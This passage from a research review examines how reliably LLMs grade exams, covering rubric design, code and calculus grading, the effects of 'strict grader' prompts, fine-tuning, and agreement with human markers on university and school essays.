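A rubric with many items can make a language model's grading less reliable. In a study of a real exam at ETH Zurich, in which 252 students agreed to take part, researchers gave GPT-4 a 22-item rubric for one 15-point problem and had it grade each student's whole solution ten times. The model often lost track of items or awarded more points than were available, and each time the program had to run the grading again. When the researchers instead supplied the sample solution and asked for one score for each of the problem's five parts, far fewer attempts failed and the scores varied less between runs.

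The finer rubric did not make the totals less accurate, though. The model's totals explained 58% of the variation in human totals (R² = .58) with 22 items, 56% with five parts and 43% with a single score for the whole problem. But the model and the human graders often disagreed on individual items. One student received 11.5 points from the humans and an average of 11.5 from the model, yet the model had given 2.7 points for five steps that the humans had given none, and had withheld almost as many from steps they had given full marks. These errors happened to cancel out in the total, but feedback based on the items would have led the student to revise the wrong things.

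Kortemeyer and colleagues suggested keeping the detailed rubric but grading one part at a time, with a few items in each request. *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024) later used this type of prompt. A detailed rubric can also help when the output is simple. On four US law exams that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 agreed best with the professors when it had the most detailed rubric, and asking it to score each element separately did not improve agreement.

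### Fatal errors that a list of criteria can miss

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment in an exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models sit this exam and asked the official committee to mark the models' judgments by its normal standards. They then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, giving it the correct legal analysis and eight criteria taken from the committee's documents.

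| Judgment written by | Use of legal provisions (of 30): committee | Use of legal provisions (of 30): GPT-4o | Total (of 100): committee | Total (of 100): GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and must make no "cardinal errors". The committee found such errors in all three judgments. One of Bielik's mistakes was to date its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. The ban on cardinal errors is not one of the eight criteria, and adding up points cannot replace it, because an error removes at most the points for the criteria it affects. A judgment that gets no points for its use of the law loses 30 and can still score 70.

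So a grader could apply all eight criteria perfectly and still pass a candidate who should fail. The remedy, as in the disease rubric, is a separate yes-or-no check for each fatal error and a cap on the score that code applies after adding up the points. Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors are enough on their own to fail a law exam, which is a good reason to decide which ones count as fatal before grading starts.

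But a cap alone would not have fixed GPT-4o's grading. The committee scored all three judgments below 50 points, so they would have failed even without a rule on cardinal errors. GPT-4o also misapplied the criteria it had. The criterion on legal provisions was whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable law, but it did not name the provisions that decided this case. GPT-4o gave Claude's judgment 28 of the 30 points even though it cited articles that do not exist. Polished legal prose may have been enough to satisfy such a general criterion, and the committee members admitted that the judgments had seemed sound at first glance.

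A criterion that named the decisive article and the conclusion the candidate had to draw from it would have been harder to satisfy with good style. Nobody has tested whether it would have lowered GPT-4o's scores. The study covers only three judgments, all written by models, and its grader is now old. Still, it shows that having the official criteria and the right answer does not guarantee that a grader can use them.

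### Letting an LLM draft the rubric

Good rubrics take time to write. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark for which experts spent about three hours on each question and its rubric, so it is tempting to have an LLM write the rubric as well.

In an early test of model-written rubrics, described by the University of Georgia, Xuansheng Wu, Xiaoming Zhai and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral, written answers from middle-school science students and had it write its own rubrics. Its grading was 33.5% accurate without human rubrics and just over 50% accurate with them. The model tended to over-credit students by looking for keywords and assuming understanding they had not shown. When a student mentioned a rise in temperature, for example, it assumed the student knew that the particles would move faster. But Mixtral was a weak grader even with a good rubric, so the figures provide little evidence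 about how well current models write rubrics.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, developed a method that improves a model's first draft by trying it out on sample answers. The researchers collect answers to the task from a strong model and a weak one. The method then has three stages:

1. Generate and select. An LLM writes five draft rubrics. For each criterion, the program calculates the share of strong answers that meet it minus the share of weak answers that do, and it keeps the draft with the highest average.
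2. Add. The LLM takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers everything the task asks for. It then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss, and an answer that meets every criterion. A separate reviewer, which cannot see the rubric, looks for faults and omissions in these answers, and the LLM turns them into new criteria.
3. Prune. The program deletes criteria that weak answers meet clearly more often than strong ones, and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

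The number in the first stage is equivalent to the discrimination of an exam question, but it compares a strong and a weak model instead of strong and weak students. It has the same weakness. If the strong model also writes longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will look good.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics on professional, consumer and health tasks. For each task, they ranked answers from eight other models by the generated rubric and by an expert-written one. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was .36 for first drafts, .41 after one round of adding and pruning, and .43 after two. In the first round, most of the gain came from the invented answers. Checking the rubric against the wording of the task made no difference on average.

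These correlations are low, but eight answers from mostly capable models are hard to rank, and two experts' rubrics would not match perfectly either. Students' answers may also fail in ways that models' answers do not. The researchers recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. A teacher could similarly test a draft rubric on strong and weak scripts from an earlier year. For the disease question, a deliberately bad answer might well contain the right number with the wrong interpretation, which would show the need for the last row of the table.

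At the University of California, Irvine, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base new rubrics on ones that have already worked. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* describes how they built a small library of rubrics for common types of calculus problem and refined them on real quiz answers. For a new problem, they give an LLM the question, a reference solution and the closest rubric in the library, and ask it to write a new rubric in the same detail. They report that a person usually has to make only light edits, such as adding a newly discovered misconception. This is a description of their practice, not a controlled comparison with rubrics written from scratch. Nagl finds that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones, but mostly in studies that, unlike Yu, Liu and colleagues, gave the model no reference solution.

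Even a good draft contains decisions that a model cannot base on the solution. The solution to the disease question doesn't show whether the explanation should be worth one point or three, how much a first-year student can manage in the time, or whether the reversed interpretation should fail the answer. Nagl suggests that the draft should mark whether each criterion comes from the task, the solution, the examiner's notes or the model's own assumption. The examiner can then concentrate on the assumptions.

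The examiner should settle all this before grading begins, and any later change has to apply to every student. If the odds method first appears in script 40, the examiner adds it to the rubric and has the first 39 scripts regraded on the changed criteria.

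## Grading calculations and code

The hard part of grading calculations and code is deciding how much credit to give a partly correct solution. These tasks otherwise seem well suited to LLM graders, because each step follows from the last and most steps are clearly right or wrong.

### One grading call

At King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, sent the model one request, or call, for each question of each student. A call contained:

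1. a short instruction describing the grader's role
2. the question, its rubric and the marks for each task
3. a reference solution and general grading guidelines
4. the student's code and notes as plain text.

The model returned a score and a rationale, and a program added up the scores. The prompt template in Sapkota and Murshed (2026), *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, also requires the credit for each criterion and the part of the answer that earned it, so an examiner can see where a disputed point was given or lost.

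A calculus question from the University of California, Irvine, shows how partial credit works. Students had to add up the infinite series with terms 2^(n−1) / 3^(n+3), starting at n = 3. The first term is 4/729 and each term is two-thirds of the one before, so the sum is

(4/729) / (1 − 2/3) = 4/243.

One rubric that Yu and colleagues used gives one point each for the ratio, the first term and the sum of the series, 4/243. A student with a perfect setup and a small arithmetic slip gets half of the last point, or 2.5 in total.

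Suppose another student starts at n = 1 by mistake. The first term becomes 1/81, and the same formula gives 1/27. This student earns the point for the ratio and loses the one for the first term. The last point is debatable because the rubric requires 4/243, but a rule on carried-forward errors would give credit for applying the formula correctly to the wrong number. Unless the rubric settles whether the answer is worth one point or two, a model may score the same mistake differently from one script to the next.

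Grading instructions also need to cover abandoned attempts. One Irvine student began an integral with the wrong substitution, left it on the page and then solved the problem correctly. The model took off a point for the false start, but gave full marks after the researchers told it not to penalise false starts that the student later corrects.

### Comparing a model with two human graders

The KAUST study is unusually informative because two people independently graded every script. In the first exam, 570 students wrote programs for three computer-vision tasks worth 35 points in total. Twenty graders worked in ten fixed pairs. The two scores for a script differed by 2.61 points on average, with averages for individual pairs ranging from 0.85 to 3.55. On one script, the two scores differed by 24.1 points.

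Habibullah and colleagues tried 171 combinations of model and prompt. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with the default prompt, had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.64 points against the average of the two human scores. This is well below 2.61, but the comparison overstates how well the model grades relative to a person. One more law professor would seem to outperform the others for the same reason if compared with the panel's average.

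We can estimate this advantage by assuming that each human score is the deserved score plus an independent error with variance σ². The difference between two graders then has variance 2σ². Averaging two graders halves their error variance, so the difference between a third grader and that average has variance σ² + σ²/2 = 1.5σ². The typical gap is therefore √(1.5/2), or about 0.87, times as large. The MAE between the two humans is 2.61, so a third human who grades as accurately as they do would have an MAE of about 2.26 against their average. GPT-5.5's MAE of 2.43 is lower than the gap between the two humans but slightly higher than 2.26, which is the fairer comparison.

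The researchers also ran a paired test that compares individuals with individuals. For each student, they averaged the model's distance from the two human scores and subtracted the distance between the humans:

d = ½(|AI − G₁| + |AI − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|.

A negative average means the model disagreed with the humans less than the humans did with each other. The table gives the results with the default prompt.

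| Model | MAE against human average | Mean d (95% interval) | Compared with a human grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.64 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.36) | Better |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | −0.37 (−0.55 to −0.18) | Better |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, reasoning on | 2.05 | −0.19 (−0.39 to +0.01) | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.41) | No clear difference |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, reasoning off | 3.34 | +1.03 (+0.77 to +1.29) | Worse |
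| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | +1.13 (+0.88 to +1.37) | Worse |

Two models beat a human grader on this exam, and two others roughly matched one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 ran with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their performance. Switching it on helped Flash-Lite a lot but did not help Gemini 3 Flash on a smaller sample.

"Better" here means agreeing more closely with the human graders, and a model could share their mistakes. The researchers removed all program output before sending the students' code to the models, and nobody ran the programs as part of the models' grading. The researchers did not measure how often the models rejected valid but unconventional code.

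As in the ETH Zurich exam, the totals look better than the scores for individual questions. With reasoning off, Flash-Lite gave totals 1.78 points too low on average, because it marked the second question 2.12 points too low, the first slightly too low and the third 0.63 points too high. Its rank correlation with the human scores was .84 for the total but only .65 for the second question.

Removing the reference solution from the prompt affected Flash-Lite much more than removing the guidelines or the breakdown of marks, which barely changed its error. Without the solution, its grades went from 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high, which suggests that it had relied on the solution to identify what was missing from students' answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, removing the solution reduced the MAE from 7.49 to 3.12. With the solution, Qwen had often penalised students for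 using different variable names or ordering the layers of a neural network differently. On a second exam, removing the solution did not help Qwen and made Flash-Lite much worse.

### The "strict grader" instruction

An examiner who finds a model too generous might tell it to be strict. Habibullah and colleagues tested this with three sentences. In the first, they called the model a harsh teaching assistant. In the second, they told it to give the lowest defensible score to work that was incomplete or buggy, or that departed from the rubric. The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

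With the default prompt, 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had MAEs between 2.85 and 7.49. The strict instruction raised the MAEs of 14 of them to 8 or more, which the researchers treat as unusable. Three models gave nearly every student a total of zero.

To find the cause, the researchers kept the harsh role and added each of the other two sentences separately. The table shows the MAE for three models. Giving every script zero produces an MAE of about 26, because the average script earned 26 points.

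| Model | Default prompt | Harsh role only | Plus "lowest score" | Plus "no partial credit" | All three sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The two sentences about withholding credit caused most of the damage, and either one alone was enough to cause serious errors. The harsh tone did little damage by itself. When the researchers kept both sentences but called the assistant "fair", Mistral still had an MAE of 25.05. The ban on partial credit contradicts a rubric that awards it, and it also requires the model to judge whether a program runs without executing it.

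Both human graders gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave the same answer zero. The model wrote in its rationale that the student had completed most tasks correctly, and it listed credits adding up to 10 points. The researchers checked the rationales from two models by hand and found such contradictions in 20% of one model's zeros on that question and 43% of the other's.

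The score may have followed the ban on partial credit while the rationale followed the rubric. If so, removing the breakdown of marks should have reduced the conflict, but it made the errors worse in all five models tested. The breakdown may instead have anchored the score above zero. The experiments can't establish the cause, and some models failed in other ways, such as marking everyone down without giving many zeros.

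Asking for one criterion at a time brought only one of four models back into the usable range. The researchers also had each model grade with both the strict and the default prompt, then settle the differences in a third call. This brought the errors back to roughly the default level but took three calls instead of one, so it would be simpler to delete the strict instruction.

Larger models were not reliably more accurate under the strict instruction. The mean absolute error (MAE) of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, reached 21.02, while Qwen3-Coder-480B's rose only from 3.14 to 3.78. The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stayed in the usable range but became harsher. GPT-5.5's marks went from 1.65 points too low on average to 4.25 points too low.

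### Why strictness helped on the second exam

Habibullah and colleagues repeated the experiment on a machine-learning exam from another course, with 1,038 students and about 65 points. The two human scores differed by 5.13 points on average, so a third human would have an MAE of about 4.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.40) and GPT-5.5 (3.54) did better, and Claude Opus 5 (4.37) was about level.

The strict instruction made ten of the 17 open models worse, including four that became unusable, and improved the other seven. With the default prompt, 15 of the 17 had given students too much credit, so the extra harshness partly cancelled an existing error. Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 10.44 points too high on average to 1.55 too low, and its MAE fell from 11.12 to 5.58. On the first exam, where it already marked too low, the same instruction raised its MAE from 4.50 to 14.91.

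Telling a model to be lenient had equally unpredictable effects. It lowered GPT-5.4's MAE from 4.69 to 2.69 on the first exam and raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second. An examiner therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked on one exam will work on the next, but can check whether the model is too harsh or too generous by computing its average signed error on some human-graded scripts from the new exam. The 17 open models' errors on the two exams were essentially uncorrelated, so a model's accuracy on one exam was not a good guide to its accuracy on the other.

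### What fine-tuning repaired

The researchers then trained five small open models on the human grades using LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to an existing model. They combined about 3,900 graded answers from both exams and tested the models on answers from students they had left out of the training.

| | Computer-vision exam | Machine-learning exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
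| Gap between the two humans | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| Average MAE before training | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| After training on the other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| After training on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |

Before training, all five models were worse than a human grader on both exams. After training, by the paired test, they were better than the human grader in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and level in the tenth. A few of the nine results were close.

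Training also removed nearly all the error that strict instructions had added. Before training, the full strict instruction raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's MAE on the first exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After training, its MAE was 1.89 without the instruction and 1.85 with it. None of three harsh instructions raised the MAE of any of the five trained models by more than 0.32 on either exam, but one model still drifted by 1.81 points when told to be lenient.

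These results come from new students answering questions that the models had seen in training. Models trained only on the other exam improved, but on average they still graded worse than a third human would. A department would therefore have to grade a few hundred scripts by hand before it could expect similar results. That makes sense for a very large course or for questions reused each year, but a small course with a new exam would gain less.

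### Strict and permissive marking in mathematics

Prompt wording also matters in mathematics, where students often have the right idea but justify it badly. Sapkota and Murshed compared two grading policies on a discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions and 28 students. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The permissive policy gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but prohibited the model from inferring missing reasoning.

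The permissive policy brought total scores closer to the human ones for all six configurations of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error, and its mean absolute error fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points. An error of 8 points is still large because the human totals spanned only about 30 points. Sapkota and Murshed had added the permissive policy after early results looked too harsh, so some improvement is unsurprising.

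Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the human totals fell from .58 to .34 under the permissive policy. Its scores were closer to the right level but seemed to separate stronger from weaker students less well. But with 28 students, a correlation of .34 is compatible with anything from about zero to .63, so the apparent fall may be noise. The policy also did not help on every question. On the last one, Gemini's error rose slightly and its correlation dropped from .42 to .08.

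No configuration matched the human score exactly on more than 22% of answers. This figure is hard to interpret because the study compared the models with a single reference score and did not measure how often a second person would have matched it.

The researchers may have added errors by running the models through commercial chat interfaces, with files containing many students' work. Claude Opus 4.7 hit a usage limit partway through, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave unacceptable results until the researchers split the data into three parts. The KAUST approach of one call per question avoids these problems and makes it easy to repeat a single failed call.

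### Short commands in a Linux exam

Human graders can agree much more closely when the answers are short. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,200 answers from an operating systems exam in Spain. Students wrote commands for 16 exercises, from displaying files to managing running processes. Three instructors independently graded every answer, using a rubric that listed accepted solutions and deductions for common mistakes.

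The instructors differed by 0.028 points on average, on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro with the same rubric, differed from their consensus by 0.100 points on average, over three times as much. Its intraclass correlation (ICC) with that consensus was .888, while the instructors reached .949 among themselves. Both comparisons gave the model an advantage, because it was measured against a consensus and its version of the ICC ignored consistent harshness or generosity. A model that beats human graders on an exam they find hard to mark consistently may therefore fall well short of them on another.

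All four models graded more accurately with the rubric. GPT-5.2's MAE fell from 0.184 to 0.132, and Gemini's from 0.144 to 0.100. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues say the prompt without a rubric contained no correct answer, but the version they print includes the correct answer. If they used that version, the experiment measured what a rubric adds when the model already has the solution, much like the law-exam comparison in *GradeLegal*.

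Agreement was lower for more complex commands. The models also used the scale differently from the instructors, who mostly gave zero, half or nearly full marks and averaged 350 zeros and 557 perfect scores each. GPT-5.2, which could award marks in steps of 0.05, gave only 213 zeros and 381 perfect scores even with the rubric. Limiting the models to the steps that the instructors use might reduce such differences, but the study did not test this. Running each command on a test system would be a better way to check whether it works, and the model could then judge partial credit for those that fail.

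### Handwritten calculus

When grading handwritten work, a grader can make a mistake before it assesses the mathematics. The Irvine system cut each page into answer boxes, had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe every box and then graded the transcription. Its scores were for reference only. Teaching assistants gave the official grades on the quizzes, which were worth about 10% of the course grade.

Yu and colleagues judged about 88% of the transcriptions acceptable, meaning perfect or good enough to grade. On 171 difficult solutions, GPT-4.1-mini produced acceptable transcriptions for 84%, compared with 55% for Mathpix, a specialised tool for reading mathematics. Most of the remaining failures involved fractions inside fractions, where the model assigned terms to the wrong fraction bar. Crossed-out work and diagrams also caused errors. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so newer models may well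 do better.

The model's advantage over Mathpix came partly from using context to work out what a student meant. It could restore a missing bracket or recognise a faint minus sign, which prevented unfair deductions. But the same ability can hide a student's mistake. When one student wrote 3 + 2 = 6, the model transcribed it as 3 + 2 = 5 in one of three runs, so the grader would not have seen the error. Telling the model not to correct mistakes stopped this in repeated runs on that script, though unwanted corrections remained in fewer than 2% of samples overall.

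The model sometimes wrote a complete solution for an empty answer box. Printing the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes suppressed this. Final answers were still easier to misread than the working above them because they had little context.

On 3,945 answers, the system's scores averaged 0.40 points below those of the teaching assistants. Depending on the quiz, between 68% and 86% were within one point, but one point is a third of the marks on a three-point question. The researchers attribute most of the larger deductions to transcription errors or lenient teaching assistants. In some cases, the system gave a higher score because of the rubrics. One student made algebraic errors in a derivative, found only one of two critical points and did not calculate the maximum. The teaching assistant chose from a few broad categories and gave 2 points, while the system added up credit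 for separate steps and gave 5.

More than twenty reviewers also checked 3,851 answers using the model's own rubrics, and over 90% of their scores were within a point of the model's. They were reviewing the model's output, which may have pulled their scores closer to its own. When two reviewers scored the same 171 difficult solutions with a shared rubric, they gave identical scores only about 45% of the time, so exact agreement is a demanding standard here too.

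The reviewers judged 80% of the model's evaluations fully correct, 10% acceptable and 11% incorrect. In a separate survey of 301 students, about 60% called the feedback mostly or very accurate. Apart from transcription errors, the reviewers found two main faults. The model penalised valid methods that the rubric did not list. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by grading with two rubrics and keeping the higher score. The model also gave too much credit to answers that followed the expected steps but contained incorrect reasoning, which leads to false passes in a practice quiz.

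## Grading essays

A grader can check a calculation one step at a time. An essay also contains facts to check, but most of its grade depends on qualities that come in degrees, such as how coherent the argument is and how well the writer handles evidence against it. The grader must also weigh these qualities against each other. A bold argument with little evidence and a careful summary with hardly any argument might both get 62 out of 100.

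Two experts can understand an essay equally well and still mark it differently, because one cares more about the argument and the other about command of the research. Marking criteria rarely resolve these differences. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) report that graders of Estonia's school-leaving essay have to decide whether a title is "captivating" and the vocabulary "rich and unique". OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a research project led by the University of Cambridge, attributes many such gaps between marks to "legitimate differences in academic judgement".

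Other gaps between graders' scores are probably mistakes. Two experts grade each upper-secondary essay in Estonia, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. This happened with 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Students appealed 165 scores over the two years, and more than half of the appeals succeeded.

### The OpRaise study

For OpRaise, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology assignments they had written between 2022 and 2025. The 133 from Cambridge were exam essays, the 456 from Manchester Metropolitan University were coursework, and the 172 from Nottingham were a mixture. Each had one official mark, which had gone through the university's usual moderation. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them all.

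In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) first tried 27 prompts per model on 153 of the essays. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about typical marks, and how they instructed the model to reach its decision. For each model, the researchers kept the prompt with the smallest error and tested it on the other 608 essays. None of these three prompts contained the university's full rubric. Including it helped no model and raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. The rubrics that helped GPT-5 in *GradeLegal* were specific to one question, whereas the universities' rubrics described what work in each degree band generally looks like.

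The table shows results for a weighted average of the three models' marks. The degree bands are first (70 and above), upper second (60s), lower second (50s), third (40s) and fail.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Same degree band as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Rank correlation with human marks | .68 | .48 | .39 |
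| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | .61 | .42 | .34 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Root mean square error | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Root mean square error if every essay got the average mark | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

Corsi and colleagues compare the rank correlations with published correlations of .47 to .93 between human markers. Cambridge's correlation is within that range, Nottingham's is at the bottom of it and Manchester Met's is below it.

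The models look less impressive in the last two rows. Root mean square error is like MAE but gives more weight to large errors. At Nottingham and Manchester Met, the models' errors were only slightly smaller than those of a grader that gave every essay the same mark. Band agreement was also weak. At Manchester Met, 36% of the essays had human marks in the 60s, so giving every essay an upper second would have matched the human band about as often as the models did. At Cambridge, it would have matched the human band for 53% of the essays, ten percentage points below the models. The rank correlations are well above zero at all three universities, so the models did recognise some differences in quality, but little of the agreement in a headline figure such as 53% took any skill.

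When the report came out in May, the researchers suspected that the models did best at Cambridge because its grades had the narrowest range, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The full analysis in October mostly ruled this out. Nottingham's marks had the narrowest range, and the different mix of grades explained only 12% of the gap in mean absolute error between Cambridge and Manchester Met. Even among essays with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking. The study can't separate these because it had only one human mark per essay.

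### Consistent models and shared errors

The models were consistent when they re-marked 100 essays over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed closely with each other (intraclass correlation of .91), although all three chose the same degree band for only 56% of the essays.

Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably beat the best single model. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share their errors, because all three marked too high or all three too low on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The errors were still correlated after they controlled for the human mark.

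Errors by the human markers could also explain this pattern. If a human marker was unfairly harsh on a good essay, three models that all marked it accurately would all appear too generous. Controlling for the human mark doesn't remove this effect, because the human mark is wrong. Some of the "shared error" may therefore be accurate marking, and only further human marks on the same essays could show how much. A second model agreeing with the first is still weak evidence that a mark is right, since the models agreed with each other most at Manchester Met, where they agreed with the human markers least.

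### Do models favour the middle?

OpRaise reports that the models gave middling marks to weak and strong essays alike. On average, essays that humans marked below 50 got 11.6 points more from the models, and essays that humans gave First-class marks got 11.9 points less. The models and humans agreed most closely at marks around 60.

An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose a grader ranks every essay correctly but pulls each mark 40% of the way towards 60:

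new mark = 60 + 0.6 × (old mark − 60).

A failing 38 becomes 46.8, above a pass mark of 40, and a First-class 75 becomes 69. Any essay that deserves more than 26.7 passes. The rank correlation is still 1, but a student who uses this grader to check a draft that deserves 38 will see a passing mark.

However, when the gap between two graders is plotted against one grader's marks, regression to the mean produces some of this pattern whenever the graders agree imperfectly. Suppose two human graders both average 60, and their marks are equally spread and correlate at .5. The essays that the first grader gives 80 are mostly good, but the first grader was also generous to some of them. The second grader has no reason to be generous to the same essays and gives them 70 on average. For the same reason, essays that get 40 from the first grader average 50 from the second. The second grader therefore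 seems to favour the middle, but the first grader would seem to do so if we plotted the gap against the second grader's marks instead.

The slope of a line through such a plot depends on both agreement and spread:

slope = correlation × (spread of the AI marks / spread of the human marks).

The slope for OpRaise's combined marks was .27, meaning that a 10-point difference between two human marks corresponded to an average difference of 2.7 points between the AI marks. The published figures imply a correlation of about .45 between the AI and human marks, and an AI spread about 60% as wide as the human one. Even if the two spreads had been equal, the slope would have been only about .45, so disagreement about individual essays lowered the slope more than the narrower spread of the AI marks did.

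The spread of marks is better evidence of compression, because it doesn't depend on which grader's marks we group the essays by. Each model's marks were less spread out than the human marks at every university, with ratios of model to human spread from .46 (Gemini at Cambridge) to .83 (Claude at Nottingham). Random error in human marking widens the spread of human marks, so a ratio below 1 isn't necessarily a fault. If the human marks have a reliability of .6, a flawless grader's marks would have only √.6, or 77%, of their spread. At that reliability, Claude's .83 doesn't indicate compression, but Gemini's .46 is hard to explain without it.

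Corsi and colleagues may also have encouraged compression by choosing the prompts with the smallest root mean square error, because an unsure grader can reduce that error by staying near the average. If a model's marks correlate at .45 with human marks, the error is smallest when the model's marks have 45% of the spread of the human marks.

Compression is hard to undo because real marks also contain errors, and stretching the marks stretches the errors too. In the invented example, which had no such errors, we could recover the original marks exactly by dividing each distance from 60 by 0.6. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks lowered its MAE from 7.39 to 6.71, but then stretching them to match the human spread raised it to 7.58. Warning the models against bunching their marks did not improve any model's accuracy.

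*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) avoided the regression problem by using US school essays that two trained people had scored. It grouped the essays by the first person's score and measured how far each model's score was from the second person's, so the gap isn't affected if the first person was too generous to an essay. On two of the four sets of essays, all 11 models gave marks closer to the middle. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, made up of long narratives, showed the reverse. Models therefore compress marks on some tasks but not others, so anyone planning to use one has reason to check for this on their own essays.

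### Newer models

The best available test of newer models is *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, November 2026), in which models scored argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. On 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of .75 and Claude Opus 5.5 .73, about the same as the .745 reported for two humans on this dataset. That is encouraging, but with so few essays the figure for Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from .59 to .85. The test also doesn't show how these models would mark a 1,500-word university essay.

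Eighteen open-weight models scored 1,000 essays, and the best reached .60. The typical model's scores were 62% as spread out as the human scores, close to the OpRaise figure. Size was a poor guide to quality, as a model with 31 billion parameters did about as well as the best one, which has 744 billion.

Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each score level should begin on the models' scale. They conclude that the models are limited by calibration to the human scale, not by capacity. Their results only partly support this. Resetting the boundaries for the average of the three best models gave a QWK of .62, barely above the best unadjusted model. The large improvement, to .76, came when they added essay length to the formula.

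### Length and style

Essay length predicted the human scores in that dataset well, with a rank correlation of .73. A formula that used only length reached a QWK of .69, higher than any of the open models. The models' scores correlated with length at only .42. They scored short essays higher and long ones lower than the humans did, though the humans may have given length too much weight. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result matters, because the formula would do the same.

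In an October analysis, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay and combined them into six broader ones. The broader feature that mainly reflected length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both the human and the AI marks. Rich vocabulary also went with higher marks from both. Complex sentences went with higher marks only from the models, but the estimate for human marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. These findings contrast with OpRaise's claim in May, about the same essays, that the models were "oversensitive" to length, vocabulary and sentence complexity.

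Overall, the six features and the university explained 39% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11% of the variation in the human ones. Some of this difference is expected because averaging three models removes noise that no feature could predict. But the features and university also explained 32 to 37% of the variation in each model's own marks, so the models probably rely more than the human markers on the surface of the writing, especially at Cambridge and Manchester Met. At Nottingham, fewer than half of the features were more closely related to the AI marks than to the human ones.

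Length may indicate ability better in school essays than in university coursework. A school student who writes 500 words in a fixed time has usually developed an argument further than one who writes 200. University students have longer to write and often have a word limit.

Neither study tested the effect of style directly by changing an essay's style while keeping its content the same. An experiment from Estonia also leaves the effect of style unclear. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays following the exam's criteria, then graded them and gave 19 full marks. It gave students an average of 18 out of 27. No human scored the 20 essays, so they may have been excellent, or the model may have scored its own style too generously.

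### The Estonian and Cardiff studies

Karjus and colleagues are much more positive about AI grading than the OpRaise researchers. They used 1,545 essays from a national trial exam in 2024, about half from grade 9 and half from grade 12. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. The models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored one criterion per request. The researchers conclude that the models are comparable in accuracy to human raters, "always staying within the human score range".

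The study's own results contradict the second part of its claim. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of total scores fell within the human range in grade 9, and 36% to 55% did in grade 12. In grade 12, GPT-4.1 gave students an average of 4.7 points too many out of 27. Telling it to be less lenient only reduced the excess to 4.3 points.

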